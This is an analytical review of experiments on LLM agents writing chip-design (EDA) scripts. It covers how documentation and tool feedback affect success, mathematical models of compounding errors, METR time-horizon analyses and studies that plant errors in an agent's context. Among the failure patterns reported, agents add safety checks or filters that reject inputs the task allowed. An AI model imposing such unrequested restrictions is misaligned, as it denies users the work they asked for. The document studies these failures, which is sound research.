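| Well-formed | Is this string valid? | The script has no syntax errors | Yes |
| Plausible | Could this happen? | The operation makes sense for a layout | Yes |
| Documented | Did this happen, or does a record confirm it? | The functions exist and take these parameters | Yes |
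| True right now | Is this the case here, at this moment? | The right cell is open and selected | No |

The last level combines the changing state of the design, such as which cell an engineer has selected, with fixed rules that nobody wrote down, such as the requirement behind the failed deletion in the ZhuLong test. A manual could have included that requirement, and self-exploration is meant to add rules like it. The benchmark probably tests the unwritten rules more than the changing state, since each PyAether task starts in a clean session. An agent that joins an engineer halfway through a design would depend much more on the current state.

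Liu and colleagues also describe the problem mathematically. Let $\theta$ be a possible state of the design, $a_t$ the agent's action at step $t$ and $o_t$ what it then observes. The agent's belief $b_t(\theta)$ is the probability that it gives to each state, and an ideal agent would update it by Bayes' rule:

$$b_t(\theta) \propto p(o_t \mid \theta) \int p(\theta \mid \theta', a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(\theta')\, d\theta'$$

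The integral predicts how the last action changed the design, and $p(o_t \mid \theta)$ corrects the prediction with what came back. The "grounding gap" compares beliefs formed with observations to beliefs formed from the model's stored knowledge $\mathcal{K}$ alone:

$$D_{\text{grounding}}(t) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid o_{1:t}, \mathcal{K}, \text{env}) \,\|\, p_{\mathcal{K}}(\cdot)\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and "env" is the live environment. Liu and colleagues then let $\epsilon$ be the largest error in the agent's model of how observations depend on the state. They posit that, where failures come mainly from the fourth level,

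$$D_{\text{grounding}} \leq g(\epsilon)$$

for some function $g$ that never decreases as $\epsilon$ grows and that shrinks to zero as $\epsilon$ does. This bound is an assumption, and it doesn't fit the definition of the gap. Suppose that an agent thinks either of two cells is equally likely to be selected, and a perfect reading then shows that it is the first. The observation error is zero, so the bound requires a gap of zero, but the divergence is $\log 2$, or one bit. As defined, the gap measures how much the agent learned from looking, which grows as its view improves. The bound would make more sense for the distance between the agent's belief and the belief of someone who read the same output perfectly.

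The team measured how often the agent passes when it gets more or less of its tool output. They didn't measure $D_{\text{grounding}}$, $\epsilon$ or $g$. They predicted that more output would mean more passes, but anyone who thinks that information helps would predict the same, so the results are useful even without the theory.

### Removing the documents, the execution or both

The table gives Pass@1 for each version of the agent, along with the average time it spent on a task.

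| Tools available | All 449 tasks | PyAether | SKILL | Tcl | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 14.3% | 33.2% | 10.1% | 183 s |
| Documents, no execution | 68.6% | 71.1% | 52.2% | 84.6% | 226 s |
| Execution, no documents | 66.2% | 73.4% | 45.2% | 82.2% | 981 s |
| Both, without the self-exploration notes | 72.9% | 77.0% | 57.1% | 86.7% | 726 s |
| Both | 76.5% | 82.5% | 59.1% | 89.9% | 550 s |

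With both documents and execution, the agent passed 76.5% of tasks, 56.8 points more than with no tools. Documents alone produced 86% of that gain, and execution alone produced 82%. The two seem to help the agent pass mostly the same tasks. If each helped with otherwise failing tasks independently of the other, the full agent would pass about 87%, and adding the two gains would give an impossible 115%.

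Part of the reason is that the agent can look things up in the live program. Python has built-in commands for listing the functions in a module and printing their descriptions. The agent used such commands in 49.0% of its PyAether runs when it had the search tools and in 86.7% when it didn't. The Tcl programs can also list their commands and report the properties of a design. In SKILL's isolated session, the agent can only check whether a name exists, and removing the documents caused the largest drop there, 13.9 points.

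Removing the search tools did not remove every document, because some of the manual is inside the program. Live inspection is slow. Without documents, the agent took 981 seconds per task instead of 550 and still passed fewer tasks. A team that can use only one channel would probably choose documents, since they gave about the same accuracy as live inspection in less than a quarter of the time.

Three months earlier, in the ZhuLong study, Liu and colleagues had found almost the opposite on the same 158 PyAether tasks:

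| Tools available | ZhuLong, August (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | November study (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 14.3% |
| Documents only | 37.3% | 71.1% |
| Execution only | 34.2% | 73.4% |
| Both | 78.5% | 82.5% |

In August, documents and tool feedback each helped little alone, but the agent scored more than twice as high with both as with either one. Unlike the November agent, the August agent had up to three attempts at each task and no separate keyword search. Neither difference looks large enough to explain the conflict, because the August agent scored 62.7% with one attempt and both documents and tool feedback, close to the 60.1% that the same Flash model scored in the November harness.

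The difference in models is the more likely explanation. If so, documents alone raised the weaker model's score by 14 points and the stronger model's by 57 on the same tasks, which would strongly support the view that models differ greatly in how well they use what they read. But this explanation is still a guess, because the November study did not run the Flash model with only one channel, and the documentation may have improved in the meantime.

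### Running code without seeing the result

An agent that can run code can both act on the program and see what happened. Liu and colleagues separated these two abilities by leaving the documents and the execution tool in place and changing only what the agent saw after running its code. One version saw nothing. Another saw only whether the code had passed or failed. The full version also saw the printed output, the error trace, the outcome of each check and any design state it had asked for.

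| Read-back | All 449 tasks | PyAether | SKILL | Tcl | Time per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.8% | 73.4% | 50.7% | 84.5% | 274 s | 16.6 |
| Pass or fail | 71.9% | 74.6% | 57.2% | 86.0% | 682 s | 43.2 |
| Full output | 76.5% | 82.5% | 59.1% | 89.9% | 550 s | 25.6 |

When the agent could run code but not see the results, it passed 68.8% of tasks, compared with 68.6% when it had documents but could not run code. Running code therefore helped very little until the agent could see the results. This is the study's cleanest finding, because the agent, the documents and the ability to act were the same in all three versions.

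The agent was less accurate with pass-or-fail feedback than with full output, and it cost more to run. The feedback showed that something was wrong but not what, so the agent made many more tool calls to find out. A builder who shortens the feedback to save on input could easily pay more overall.

Pass-or-fail feedback improves on no feedback by only 3.1 points, with a reported 95% interval of 0.4 to 5.8. That interval was calculated as if all 2,245 runs were independent, although each of the 449 tasks appears five times. Liu and colleagues expect a fuller analysis to narrow the interval, but such an analysis could also widen it if the effect varies a lot between tasks. They treat this result as secondary.

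On the PyAether tasks, the team also limited how often the agent could run code. It passed 63.8% of tasks with one execution, 69.1% with three, 77.7% with ten and 82.5% with no limit. These figures overstate the value of the feedback from each extra execution. An agent that could not run code at all passed 71.1%, more than the agent with one execution, which is hard to explain if the limit only withheld information. Tight limits also left some runs unfinished, which probably accounts for much of the loss.

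In another variant, each execution returned the result of the previous one. The agent scored 73.0%, which Liu and colleagues place between the scores for three and ten executions. The comparison with the agent that received no read-back, which scored 73.4%, is more informative. Feedback that arrived one step late had no measurable benefit on these tasks. Perhaps the agent gained something from the old results and lost as much by applying them to the wrong script, but the scores can't show this.

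### Terse error logs

SKILL had the lowest score with all tools available, even though its tasks match the PyAether ones. It also had the least informative errors. Only 0.2% of SKILL's error logs gave a line number, compared with 88.6% for PyAether, and the median log was 67 characters, compared with 262. A typical SKILL log names a function but doesn't give the location or cause of the failure.

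The read-back results support the idea that detail in the feedback matters. Replacing pass-or-fail feedback with full output added 7.9 points on PyAether but 1.9 on SKILL, presumably because SKILL's full output often contains little more than the pass-or-fail result.

Poor logs also wasted time. The SKILL runs that hit the time limit made a median of 23 executions, compared with 4 for successful runs. About half of those 23 ended in the isolated session's own 150-second timeout. The agent could solve most of these tasks, since 61 of the 73 runs that hit the time limit were on tasks it passed in another round.

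In Liu and colleagues' counts, SKILL had 183 more failures than PyAether over five rounds, and in 130 of those the agent returned a wrong script. These counts do not support their further claim that SKILL's whole deficit came from runs that produced no usable script, most of which timed out. Terse logs may have caused some of the wrong scripts too. Switching on SKILL's debugging option, passing the trace to the agent and rerunning the tasks would test this directly.

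However, a line number might not be enough. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, varied the feedback that two small models received in 50 text-based games. Telling a model where its action had failed and what value the game had found there helped little more than the raw error message. Adding a list of the values the game would accept raised success by more than 40 points for both models. Such a list narrows the answer as well as explaining the error, and few engineering programs could supply one. Still, the result suggests that feedback is most useful when it includes what would work.

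### Errors that the feedback does not expose

With every tool available, the agent still failed nearly a quarter of the benchmark. Liu and colleagues sort the wrong scripts that they could explain into four patterns:

- The agent chose a plausible but wrong function or field name.
- It added a safety check that rejected inputs the task allowed.
- It settled an ambiguity in the task the wrong way, such as what to do at a boundary or how to represent a value.
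- It broke a rule of the host program, such as by passing the wrong type of value or using a function that needs a graphical session.

In one Innovus task, the agent had to find the nets (electrical connections) with a weight of 2. Its script selected nets with that weight but also required them to be marked as carrying signals, which the task hadn't specified. The script ran without errors and reported 1,869 nets instead of the correct 1,872. The agent couldn't detect the three missing nets from the output, because 1,869 was a plausible count. It would have had to rerun the query without the extra condition and notice the difference.

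Liu and colleagues attribute most of these failures to hidden facts about the live program. That explanation fits the first and last patterns better than the other two. An agent that rejects an input the task allows has made a mistake about its instructions, which were in its context state from the start. These cases better fit the premise that a model can fail to use information in its input, and better read-back would help only if the agent tested its own assumptions.

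An agent can also get feedback without running its program. PyAether makes function names available whether or not a working function lies behind them, so an agent can call an invented function or pass the wrong type of value without causing an error in its own tests. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting*, built a checker that compares a finished script with rules drawn mainly from the documentation. On the 158 PyAether tasks, the checker raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 81.0% to 87.3%. The gain is ten tasks in a single round, so its exact size is uncertain. Most of the rules were already in the manual, so the gain probably came from presenting a rule when the agent had just broken it.

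### Similar experiments outside chip design

In *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration*, Hellin, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable experiment on building information models, which are digital descriptions of a building's parts and their properties. Software packages name these properties differently, so a door's width may appear as `Width`, `Rough Width`, `NominalWidth` or, in a German model, `Breite (B)`. The researchers asked an agent 514 questions about such models and varied whether it could run code repeatedly or only once, what extra help it had, and which of two language models it used.

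| Agent | No documentation | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7, runs code repeatedly | 56.0% | 56.6% |
| GLM 4.5 Air (a weaker model), runs code repeatedly | 25.7% | 30.6% |
| GLM 4.7, runs code once | 19.1% | 20.6% |

Running code repeatedly raised the stronger model's score by about 37 points. Documentation made no measurable difference for that model but raised the weaker model's score by 4.9 points. This fits the idea that a strong model can inspect the live data instead of reading the manual. Hellin and colleagues point out that the stronger model may also have learned the Python library in training, since the library is well known. Both explanations support the rival view that better models need fewer documents, but neither suggests that they need less feedback.

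Extra help can also lower an agent's score. When Hellin and colleagues gave the weaker model a set of ready-made functions, its score fell from 25.7% to 15.4% because it kept calling them without making progress until it ran out of steps.

Feedback mattered far more in Simulink, a program for modeling and simulating physical systems. In *SimuVerity*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to build working models from written specifications. When they took away its ability to run simulations but still let it build, inspect and compile, its average score fell from 78.46 to 7.88 out of 100.

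The test used only ten tasks, which the team picked because the agent did well on them, so its scores were likely to fall somewhat anyway. But the agent did worse on all ten, and a drop of 70 points is much too large for selection alone to explain. Removing the simulation tool seems to have disrupted how the agent worked as well as depriving it of information, since it delivered no model file in almost half of its runs without the tool.

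Much of the difference from EDA scripting, where removing execution led to a drop of only 7.9 points, is probably due to the kind of work involved. Someone who knows the right functions can often write a short layout script correctly from the manual, but no manual describes how a new aircraft model will behave in the wind.

### What the ablations mean for "precondition"

These results count against the strict claim that documents and tool feedback are each necessary for short scripting tasks. About a fifth of the attempts succeeded with neither documents nor execution, and about two-thirds succeeded with only one of them. *Sketch2Simulation* (2026) describes a system that did need retrieval, a fixed sequence of models that turns diagrams of chemical plants into simulations in Aspen HYSYS. Without retrieval, every simulation failed to run, because HYSYS won't start a case until it recognizes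 each material, and retrieval supplied the materials' names. An agent free to inspect HYSYS might have found those names another way, so the need for retrieval may come more from the system's design than from the task.

The ablations fit the graded reading better, although the measured effect of removing a part depends on what else the agent has. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating such systems, warns that an ablation result holds only for the configuration tested. In EDA-Scripting-Bench, documents raised the score by 48.9 points for an agent that could not run code and by 10.3 points for one that could. Neither figure therefore measures the value of documentation in general. In practice, an agent seems to need at least one good source of facts about the program, and which source it has matters less than it first appears.

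Liu and colleagues compare the 56.8-point gap between no tools and all tools with the 23.3-point gap between the best and worst of six models, all with the full harness. They conclude that builders have invested too little in what agents can observe. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because the tool gap starts from an agent with no tools, which nobody would use for this work, while the model gap covers six fairly capable models. Including a much weaker model would have widened the model gap, and starting from a modest set of tools would have narrowed the tool gap. The tool gap also comes only from the model with the highest overall score, and the team did not report how the other five did without tools.

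DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 68.6% of the tasks with documents alone and 66.2% with execution alone, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, the weakest of the six models, passed 53.2% with both. A team using Doubao would have gained more by switching to DeepSeek than a team using DeepSeek would have gained by adding the missing channel. This partly supports the premise that a harness can't fully make up for a weaker model, although a stronger model also writes better code.

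Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, come closer than these ablations to testing how reliably a model uses what it receives. They gave models five attempts at each problem, either independently or one after another with feedback on each failure. On HumanEval Pro, a set of short programming problems, the best and worst of four models were 10.8 points apart with independent attempts and 51.7 points apart when they received details of the failed tests after each attempt. General coding ability is unlikely to explain the wider gap, because the models were close without feedback. They differed in how well they used it. On AdvancedIF, a test of following complicated instructions, feedback instead shrank the gap between the best and worst models from 33.3 points to 6.7.

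## Mathematical models of how errors add up over many steps

The ablations in EDA scripting covered jobs that took an agent a few dozen tool calls. Agents should fail more often on longer jobs, because they have more chances to misread their documents or feedback. A short calculation shows how large this effect could be, but it rests on assumptions that don't hold for real agents.

### Success as a power of step accuracy

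Suppose that a job has $t$ steps, that an agent gets each one right with probability $p$ whatever happened before, and that one wrong step ruins the job. The chance of finishing is then $p^t$. To find the longest job that the agent can finish with probability $s$, set $p^H = s$ and take logarithms:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length. The table gives it in steps.

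| Step accuracy $p$ | Even odds of success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error and a 37% chance of completing 100. On this pessimistic reading, errors accumulate until long jobs are almost certain to fail.

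When $p$ is close to 1, $\ln p$ in the same formula is roughly $-(1-p)$, so the horizon is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a single-step test, but it makes the job an agent has a 50% chance of finishing about ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

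Reliability matters under both readings. A model that misreads one tool result in a hundred would do very well on a question-answering test but still fail half of its 69-step jobs if nothing caught the misreadings. For engineers who need near-certainty, the last column shows that even a step accuracy of 99.9% gives 99% success only on jobs of ten steps or fewer.

Applying the formula requires a definition of a step, and counting each tool call as a step can make an agent with worse feedback look more accurate. In the EDA-scripting experiment, the agent with full read-back passed 76.5% of its tasks with an average of 25.6 calls, which implies an accuracy of about 99.0% per call. With only pass-or-fail feedback, it passed 71.9% with an average of 43.2 calls, which implies about 99.2%. The second figure is higher because many of the extra calls were attempts to find out what had gone wrong.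 Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish the number of steps a job requires from the number an agent takes, and note that repeated failures can turn twenty operations into eighty.

### Clustered errors and unequal steps

Errors are not independent if some jobs are much harder than others. If an agent never errs on 90% of its jobs but gets only 90% of steps right on the rest, its average step accuracy is 99%, and the simple formula predicts 50% success on 69-step jobs. The actual success rate is about 90%, because all the errors fall on the hardest 10% of jobs. The failed deletion in the ZhuLong test looks like an error of this kind, since the agent would probably have failed at that job however careful it was elsewhere.

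Errors can also cluster within a run, if one mistake makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues found this effect when they planted wrong answers in a language model's history. In the simple mathematical model, clustering of this kind would not change the chance of success, because the first error already ruins the job. It matters only for an agent that could otherwise have recovered.

Records of ordinary runs suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a software-repair agent, whose edits with GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. A difficult file could cause both the first failure and the later ones. They also cite a comparison of repeated runs, controlled for model and task, in which a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the usual sequence if the previous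 call had. Task difficulty is a less likely explanation for this result, but an unusual call isn't necessarily wrong.

The simple model also treats every step as equally important. If only 10 of 100 steps can ruin a job, an agent with 99% accuracy finishes it 90% of the time instead of 37%. But those 10 steps may also be harder than the rest. If the agent gets them right only 90% of the time, its success rate drops to 35%, even though its average accuracy over all 100 steps could still be above 98%. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent took 98 actions in a simulated software company, and only two of them changed anything outside the agent. In those two, it renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong colleague. An average over all 98 actions would do little to explain how that run went wrong.

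### Noticing and repairing errors

The assumption that matters most for tool feedback is that an agent never corrects itself. Wang and colleagues replace it with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an uncorrected error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability $r$, fails for good with probability $b$, and otherwise stays contaminated. If $c_n$ and $x_n$ are the chances that a run is clean or contaminated after $n$ steps, then

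$$c_{n+1} = (1-q)\,c_n + r\,x_n, \qquad x_{n+1} = q\,c_n + (1-r-b)\,x_n$$

A run starts clean, so $c_0 = 1$ and $x_0 = 0$. Applying the two equations 100 times gives the chances after 100 steps. The table uses $q = 0.03$ and $b = 0.05$, the values Wang and colleagues choose for illustration.

| Chance of repair per step, $r$ | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 5% |
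| 0.05 | 31% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 58% |

The last column matters most for engineering, since a finished design with an undetected error is not a success. With no repair, the 5% in that column is the simple formula's result, $0.97^{100}$.

Better tool feedback should raise $r$. Suppose that at each step the feedback exposes an existing error with probability $v$, and that if it does, the model reads the feedback correctly and fixes the damage at that step with probability $u$. Then $r = v \times u$. A terse log might expose an error at one step in ten, and the model might repair half the errors exposed. This gives $r = 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, and 23% of runs are clean after 100 steps. If a more detailed log exposes the error half the time, $r$ rises to 0.25 and 58% of runs are clean. But if the model repairs only one exposed error in ten, the detailed log gives $r = 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$,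 and again only 23% of runs are clean.

These numbers are invented, but the multiplication explains why those who would improve the harness and those who would improve the model can both be right. A model gains little from a detailed log it cannot use, or from a log that contains only "failed", however well it reads logs. The multiplication also provides a plausible mechanism for the graded reading of "precondition", in which success on long jobs falls smoothly as the model gets worse at using its feedback.

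Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival depends mainly on the rate of detection and recovery. This is true of their example, where they hold the other rates fixed. When errors are rare, the hazard settles at roughly

$$\frac{qb}{r+b}$$

so making fewer errors helps too. With $r$ at 0.05, cutting $q$ from 3% to 1% leaves 59% of runs clean after 100 steps, about as many as raising $r$ to 0.25 does. Recovery matters most when a builder cannot easily lower the error rate, for instance because the manual omits a rule that an agent can discover only by breaking it. The unwritten rules of EDA programs are often like this.

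Repair doesn't stop errors from compounding either. With $r = 0.25$, the hazard settles at about 0.46% per step, so over a long job the agent behaves much like one that never repairs anything but gets each step right 99.54% of the time. It can manage much longer jobs than before, but it still fails eventually.

### Measured decay

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured how performance declines on longer tasks. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need, from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses, completing 23,392 runs in total. Scoring gave partial credit. For one software bug, an agent earned 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduced the number of database queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and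 0.20 for passing the tests.

The average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. If errors accumulated at the same rate for every minute of human work, both scores should have fallen steeply. Perhaps long document tasks repeat operations the agent already does well, whereas long software tasks have more parts that depend on one another.

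Difficulty is a serious alternative explanation for the decline in success on longer software tasks. The short tasks included fixing a single function, and the longest included moving a whole program from Python 2 to Python 3, which also demands different skills. An agent could do worse on the longer task because it contains harder steps, even if no error carried over from one step to the next. Separating these explanations would require tasks that differ only in length.

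*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) comes closer to such a test by using artificial tasks that repeat similar operations. Nine models each kept account balances, tracked a variable, edited a string and followed a hidden chain of nodes using a tool that revealed one link at a time. The $p^t$ curve fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. The models include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are several generations old, so the shape of the decline is more informative than its level.

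Success on the tool task seems to decline more steeply than $p^t$. If per-step accuracy is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the eight-link chains, so the formula predicts about 75% for the sixteen-link chains, but the model completed 13%. DeepSeek-V3 went from 67% to 27%, when the formula predicts 45%. The percentages are rough, because every score is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs for each, but Qwen's drop is still much too large to be due to chance.

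Mittal also found that average step accuracy in the long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Differences between tasks don't explain this well, because the comparison is between parts of the same runs. Later steps might be harder if the model has more to keep track of. But accuracy could also fall even if the model makes new mistakes at a steady rate, because one wrong account balance can make every later balance wrong. Mittal reports that models rarely recovered after a first error, which fits this second explanation and the premise that mistakes linger.

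Mittal tested whether the growing length of the input explains the decline in success by giving models the same operations with a shortened history. Success fell faster than with the full history, so the models seem to have gained more from the earlier material than they lost from its length. An agent builder who trims old tool output to save money could therefore make long runs less reliable.

Mittal's projections to other benchmarks show that mean step accuracy can be a misleading guide to success on long tasks. The mean was 0.61, which would give about 2% success over eight steps ($0.61^8$), but the paper projects 42%. The likely reason is that Mittal projected each combination of model and task separately and then averaged the results. If so, most of the predicted success on long tasks comes from a few combinations with near-perfect step accuracy.

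### Whether the hazard rises or falls

If mistakes persist and harm later work, an agent's hazard should rise during a run. The three-state model predicts this rise even though its rates are constant, because every run starts without errors and can fail only after one occurs. Researchers have tried to determine whether the hazard rises or falls using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

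Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at METR, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work explains how success falls with task length. An agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Forethought's version of the paper gives a rationale much like the one behind $p^t$, that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt.

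In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the proposal. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/a)^k}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$, and $a$ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls if $k$ is smaller and rises if it is larger. The estimates of $k$ for AI models clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for humans was about 0.37. Ord concluded that an agent's hazard declines as a task goes on. Taken literally, this counts against the premise that mistakes linger, because an agent deep into a task would be less likely to fail in the next moment than one that has just begun.

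A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. For example, suppose an agent never fails on 90% of tasks and has a 10% chance of failing at each step on the rest. Its average hazard at the first step is 1%. After 20 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, so the average hazard among the remaining tasks is 0.13%, even though the hazard within each task has stayed constant.

The same effect can reconcile two accounts that look like rivals. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord's first proposal, treats a task as an opponent with a strength rating, as in chess, rather than as a chain of steps. In the simplest version, an agent with a horizon of $h$ beats a task of length $t$ with probability $h/(h+t)$. Now suppose instead that every task has its own constant hazard $\lambda$ and that these hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/h$. Averaging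 over tasks gives

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, h e^{-\lambda h}\, d\lambda = \frac{h}{h+t}$$

The two curves are identical, so no amount of data on success and task length could tell the accounts apart.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this. METR fits success with the curve $1/(1+(t/h)^\beta)$, where $\beta$ controls the steepness. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty $Z$, and a run succeeds with probability $e^{-Z(t/a)^k}$. For any $k \ge \beta$, some distribution of difficulties reproduces METR's curve exactly. The hazard within each task falls if $k$ is below 1, stays constant if $k$ is 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. When $\beta$ is below 1, all three are possible, so the Weibull fits cannot establish that the hazard falls.

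Repeated runs of the same task supply the missing information. If two runs are independent once the task is fixed, the chance that both succeed is the square of the chance for one:

$$\left(e^{-Z(t/a)^k}\right)^2 = e^{-2Z(t/a)^k} = e^{-Z(2^{1/k}t/a)^k}$$

The chance that two runs both succeed on a task of length $t$ equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.8 and the agent succeeds in half of its single runs at a certain length. Two runs of the same task would then both succeed 33% of the time if $k = 0.8$, 36% if $k = 1$ and 43% if $k = 2$. With a larger $k$, tasks must differ more in difficulty to produce the same curve, so runs of the same task agree more often.

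Other data show how much tasks differ in difficulty. Khanal and colleagues cite a test of customer-service agents in which GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single run and 25% of the time on all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. In METR's data, according to Zhao, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

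Zhao applied the method to two releases of METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older release, the results for all five of the strongest models were evidence against a constant or falling hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. The results from the newer release were less clear. Three of the five strong models that allowed the same comparison gave that result, but none of the ten models did when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on.

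This is some evidence for a hazard that rises within tasks, but it depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with METR's data. The spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks, and the fitted curve must have the right shape. The result also applies to progress through a task only if a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. The data would look the same if difficulty grew faster than the time humans need. Zhao suggests running agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several lengths.

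Human time also seems to be an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rose steadily with task length below and above that range. A constant hazard per human minute cannot explain this plateau, since a 30-minute task would give an agent 15 times as many chances to fail as a 2-minute one.

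### Compounding and METR's latest time horizons

Whether or not the hazard rate is constant, agents now complete much longer tasks than they used to. In March 2025, METR put the longest horizon at about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

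Under Ord's original model, a one-hour horizon means a hazard of about 1.2% per minute of human work, and a 27-hour horizon means about 0.04%. This drop illustrates the optimistic reading of $p^t$. A forecast that ruled out day-long tasks by assuming the hazard would stay at its 2025 level would have been wrong within two years.

The models might have reached these horizons by making fewer mistakes, repairing more of them, or both. The horizons don't show which, and the three-state model could fit any of these. Long horizons are therefore compatible with the claim that agents must use documents and feedback reliably, and also with the rival view that stronger models need less support. They do count against the stronger claim that only elaborate external systems can stop errors from accumulating, unless the harnesses improved as quickly as the models.

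A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to the reliability that engineers need. With a constant hazard, a model that completes half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours would complete 99% of tasks that take a person about 23 minutes. With a Weibull curve and a $k$ of 0.6, the 99% horizon is less than a minute and a half. Ord notes that the type of curve METR uses gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer than the Weibull curve does, and that the data cannot show which is right.

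The human completion times add more uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons after allowing for errors in those times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore more certain than any single horizon estimate, including the 27-hour one.

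METR's longest horizons also come from tasks whose answers a program can check. Agents can often test their own work on such tasks, which in the three-state model means a high chance of exposing an error. Agents do less well without that feedback. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, although METR rates the newest models as "borderline above the bar" on that kind of task. It also reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

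Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from general capability scores were 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam did not compare the same tasks. Weak feedback may explain some of the rest, but real work also has vaguer goals and more unwritten context. Chip design has both strong and weak feedback. A simulator can check a circuit's behavior within minutes, while the Innovus script that missed three nets gave no sign that anything was wrong.

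## Experiments that plant errors in the agent's context

Records of agent runs often show one mistake followed by several more. In 2,518 runs that Wang and colleagues cite, agents seldom noticed their own errors, and many never recovered from the first one. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, problems specific to long sessions account for 52% to 69% of failures, depending on the model. The largest group is "cascade" errors, in which a false intermediate result makes later results wrong. But, as with SWE-agent's failed edits, a hard task could cause both the early mistake and the later ones, and we can't tell from the record how the run would have gone without the early mistake.

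An experimenter can measure how much damage a mistake does by planting it in the agent's context and comparing runs of the same job with and without it. The model and the job stay the same, so a consistent difference in the later steps must come from the mistake. The experiment doesn't measure how often agents make such mistakes, and a random wrong number may do more or less damage than the plausible errors that agents make on their own.

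### A running sum with false answers in its history

In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues published an experiment in which the model has nothing to search for and nothing to plan. Its input contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In the simplest version, each turn supplies one word, and the model replies with the running total:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + D[k_t], \qquad S_0 = 0$$

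Here $k_t$ is the word at turn $t$ and $D[k_t]$ is its number. The table shows three turns with entries from their sample prompt. The false answer at turn 2 is invented for illustration.

| Turn | Word | Number | True total | Answer in the altered history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 61 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | (the model answers next) |

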